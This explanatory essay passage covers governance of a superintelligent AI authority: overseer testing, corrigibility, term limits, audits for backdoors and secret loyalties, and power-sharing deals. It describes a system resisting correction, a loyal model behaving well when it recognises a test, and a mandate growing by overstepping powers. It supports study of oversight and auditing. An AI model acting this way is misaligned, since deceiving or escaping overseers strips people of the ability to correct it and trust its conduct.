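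| Chance that an approved proposal is harmful | 0.1% | 1% |

The nominal overseer's approval gives no protection, because the proposals it approves are as likely to be harmful as proposals no one has reviewed. But it rejects almost the same share of proposals as a real overseer does, so anyone who only counted rejections could easily mistake one for the other.

People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves. For example, someone who could never factor a very large number can confirm its factors by multiplying them. This is a good reason to limit a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge its results, as Rost suggests. He also warns that the system might influence the measures people use to judge it. And if its first serious mistake were irreversible, people would learn too late that they had been wrong to trust its good record.

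### A superintelligent authority with limits

Some people might want a superintelligent system to hold a limited authority itself, for example to check that countries obey a treaty. Rost sets out five conditions for what he calls bounded superintelligent authority:

1. The system is far more capable than any person or human institution across most of the work of governing.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified area.
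3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or abolish its role.
5. Its authority ends unless people renew it at regular intervals.

He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Even so, he finds problems on all six dimensions he uses to evaluate it, and classes four of them as structural, meaning they would arise however people built the system.

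| Dimension | Existing institution he compares | What he finds | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS | People cannot assess reasons they cannot follow | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | The three parts weaken together | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | The Roman dictator | Nobody has shown how to make such a system accept correction | Technical progress |
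| Non-domination | The European Commission | The system could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that can do the job) | EU checks by national parliaments | The system's mandate tends to grow | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | One failure could bring down the whole arrangement | Better institutions |

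An expanding mandate is a form of capture that nobody has to plot. If the system checked the treaty well, parliaments might ask it to watch for pandemics too. In a financial crash, it might exceed its powers and get approval afterwards because its action worked. It might then point out, correctly, that trade and energy policy affect the treaty. Voters could approve every step and still end up governed by the system, which they never intended.

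The European Union has a procedure to stop this sort of growth. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission must review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objection but withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked support among governments. The Commission could legally have gone ahead, so the case is weak evidence that an advisory check would restrain a more capable authority.

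The power to abolish the system's role depends on corrigibility. A system that could resist correction might accept it because it wanted to, but making sure it wants to is the alignment problem again. Engineers might make resistance physically impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system this capable. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a system might accept correction because it concluded that people's trust helped it govern. People could rely on that only while the system still needed their trust.

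Someone could object that Rost judges the system by democratic standards it was bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, with central banks doing fairly well. But he defines a gap in ability as radical when overseers can no longer judge a system well enough for the usual checks to work, so his claim that those checks fail is partly true by definition. His more useful finding is that the checks would fail together. Experiments would be needed to find out how capable a system would have to be before that happened.

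### Keys, terms and audits

Under the earlier assumptions about five supervisory bodies, giving each a key and requiring a majority to turn theirs reduces the chance of capture from 5% to about 0.12%. But a president who could dismiss all five keyholders would in effect hold all five keys. The keys also control only whether a system runs. If an engineer had made the system secretly loyal to someone, all five bodies could turn their keys in good faith and start a system that served that person.

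A term limit gives people a regular chance to remove whoever has captured the authority. According to tradition, Rome made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army. He rescued it and resigned after about two weeks, although he could have stayed for six months. Rost argues that such arrangements worked while the dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. A superintelligent system might meet none of these conditions.

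Suppose an authority has a 2% chance of capture each year. If a captor can never be removed, the chance of capture within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the authority instead needs renewal every five years, and each renewal removes a captor nine times out of ten, the chance that a captor survives at least one renewal in 50 years is about 9%. If captors can control the renewal vote, renewal doesn't remove them, and the chance is again about 64%.

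Outside auditors can check an AI model for loyalties that keyholders and voters would miss. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on protecting government AI, recommends black-box tests, which examine how a model behaves, and white-box tests, which look for suspicious patterns in its weights. The paper describes backdoors that respond to a specific trigger, as well as more sophisticated loyalties that need no trigger and lead a model to pursue an attacker's interests in many situations. If a model loyal to an attacker recognised a test, it could behave well until it had a real chance to help them.

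In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that auditors need deep access. But these teams knew the model was suspicious, and it was far less capable than they were. An auditor of a superintelligent system would probably need help from another AI, and that AI could also have a secret loyalty.

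Davidson and his co-authors also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their most capable systems with more than one institution. A single authority could do both and still have one legal head. No single supplier could then corrupt all the AI it used.

### Agreements before anyone knows who will win

Rivals have a reason to share power while any of them could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They call the present uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

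They compare a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources with a 20% chance of having everything. Both give an average share of 20%, but a government that loses everything suffers more than it would gain by going from a large share to the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a share x is worth √x to a government, with x = 1 meaning everything. The guaranteed share is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The government should take the guarantee unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 45%.

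The rival has to agree as well. If the leader wins with probability p, it will accept any share of at least p². The rival, which wins with probability 1 − p, will insist on at least (1 − p)². The range of divisions both would accept has a width of 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which equals 2p(1 − p).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most its rival would concede | Range both would accept |
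|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 32 points |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 18 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

The country with a 20% chance of winning would accept as little as 4% and could get as much as 36%, so both sides could accept a deal that guarantees it 20%. Once the leader is certain to win, it has no reason to give anything up because it no longer risks losing, and the loser could not punish it for breaking a promise.

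Overconfidence could prevent a deal even earlier. If both governments thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64%, which is impossible because the two demands add up to more than 100%. But if the race had a 10% chance of ending in disaster for everyone, the gamble would be worth only 18% on average, so even a government that did not mind risk should prefer the guaranteed 20%.

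The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes nearly the opposite timing. As Amadori and colleagues report, he would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. China would have little choice but to accept, even with little reason to believe the promise.

Even a deal made early must still bind whichever country later pulls ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will help, for instance if two countries can verifiably build their automated armies to obey a treaty, or set up independent "treaty bots" to enforce it. The countries would have to install these safeguards before either was far ahead, and the leading country's superintelligent system would have to be unable to undo them. A treaty bot strong enough to restrain that country would also be a new authority worth capturing.

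Power is harder to share than money, because a country with 80% of the world's military power might be able to take the other 20%. A guarantee to share power would be more convincing if each side kept something the other could not easily destroy or do without, such as chip factories, data centres or one of the keys to the AI system.

A similar agreement could work within one country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that control, those people will have more reason to oppose any restriction. Laws on who may command automated forces are therefore easier to pass before anyone has such forces.

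### Does dispersal cure capture or hide it?

After Julius Caesar's murder, his heir Augustus avoided the title of dictator, refusing it when Romans offered it in 22 BC. The Senate still met and Rome still elected consuls every year, so authority looked divided. But Augustus could get his way in almost anything that mattered, because he commanded most of the legions and held the powers of a tribune, including a veto, without holding the office.

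Modern surveillance can be dispersed in a similar way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six AI systems used for purposes such as policing and surveillance, concludes that fragmented systems, like centralised ones, can serve authoritarian ends, and that their decentralisation lets them escape oversight. The study cannot show how common this is, because its cases were deliberately chosen and it relied on public information about secretive systems.

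The American company Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to local police forces, which can search one another's records. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run searches for federal immigration agents, whose agency had no contract with Flock. The agents could thus use something close to a national tracking system without anyone having to capture a national authority. Reporters learned of the searches from logs that an Illinois police force released, so a dispersed system can also leave evidence in many places.

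Dividing authority among several bodies protects against capture when they have separate staff, money and information, and when each can refuse an order without losing these resources. It hides capture when the bodies are separate only in name and rely on the same model, the same funder or the same person's goodwill. A single authority at least gives journalists and courts one place to look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor diffusion as safe in itself, because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Chin and colleagues add that voters keep a government's goals close to their own by threatening to remove it, but a government can also restrict what voters may say, and AI may help the government more.

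Investigators could look for hidden capture by checking who appoints and pays each body, who can update its software, and whether it has ever ruled against the people it depends on. If several bodies usually vote together, they could give some of those bodies a different AI model and different advisers. If the bodies then stopped agreeing, that would suggest they had never been judging independently.

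They could also test the overseers by planting proposals they know are harmful. A competent overseer who catches 90% of harmful proposals would on average catch nine out of ten planted ones. The nominal overseer, who rejects 5% of everything, has only about a 1% chance of catching three or more. Ten planted proposals would therefore distinguish two overseers whose ordinary records look almost identical. If an overseer caught most of the planted proposals but missed those that benefited a particular minister or company, capture would be a better explanation than incompetence. The test can include only dangers its designers already understand, so an overseer could pass it and still miss a plan that only a superintelligent system would think of.
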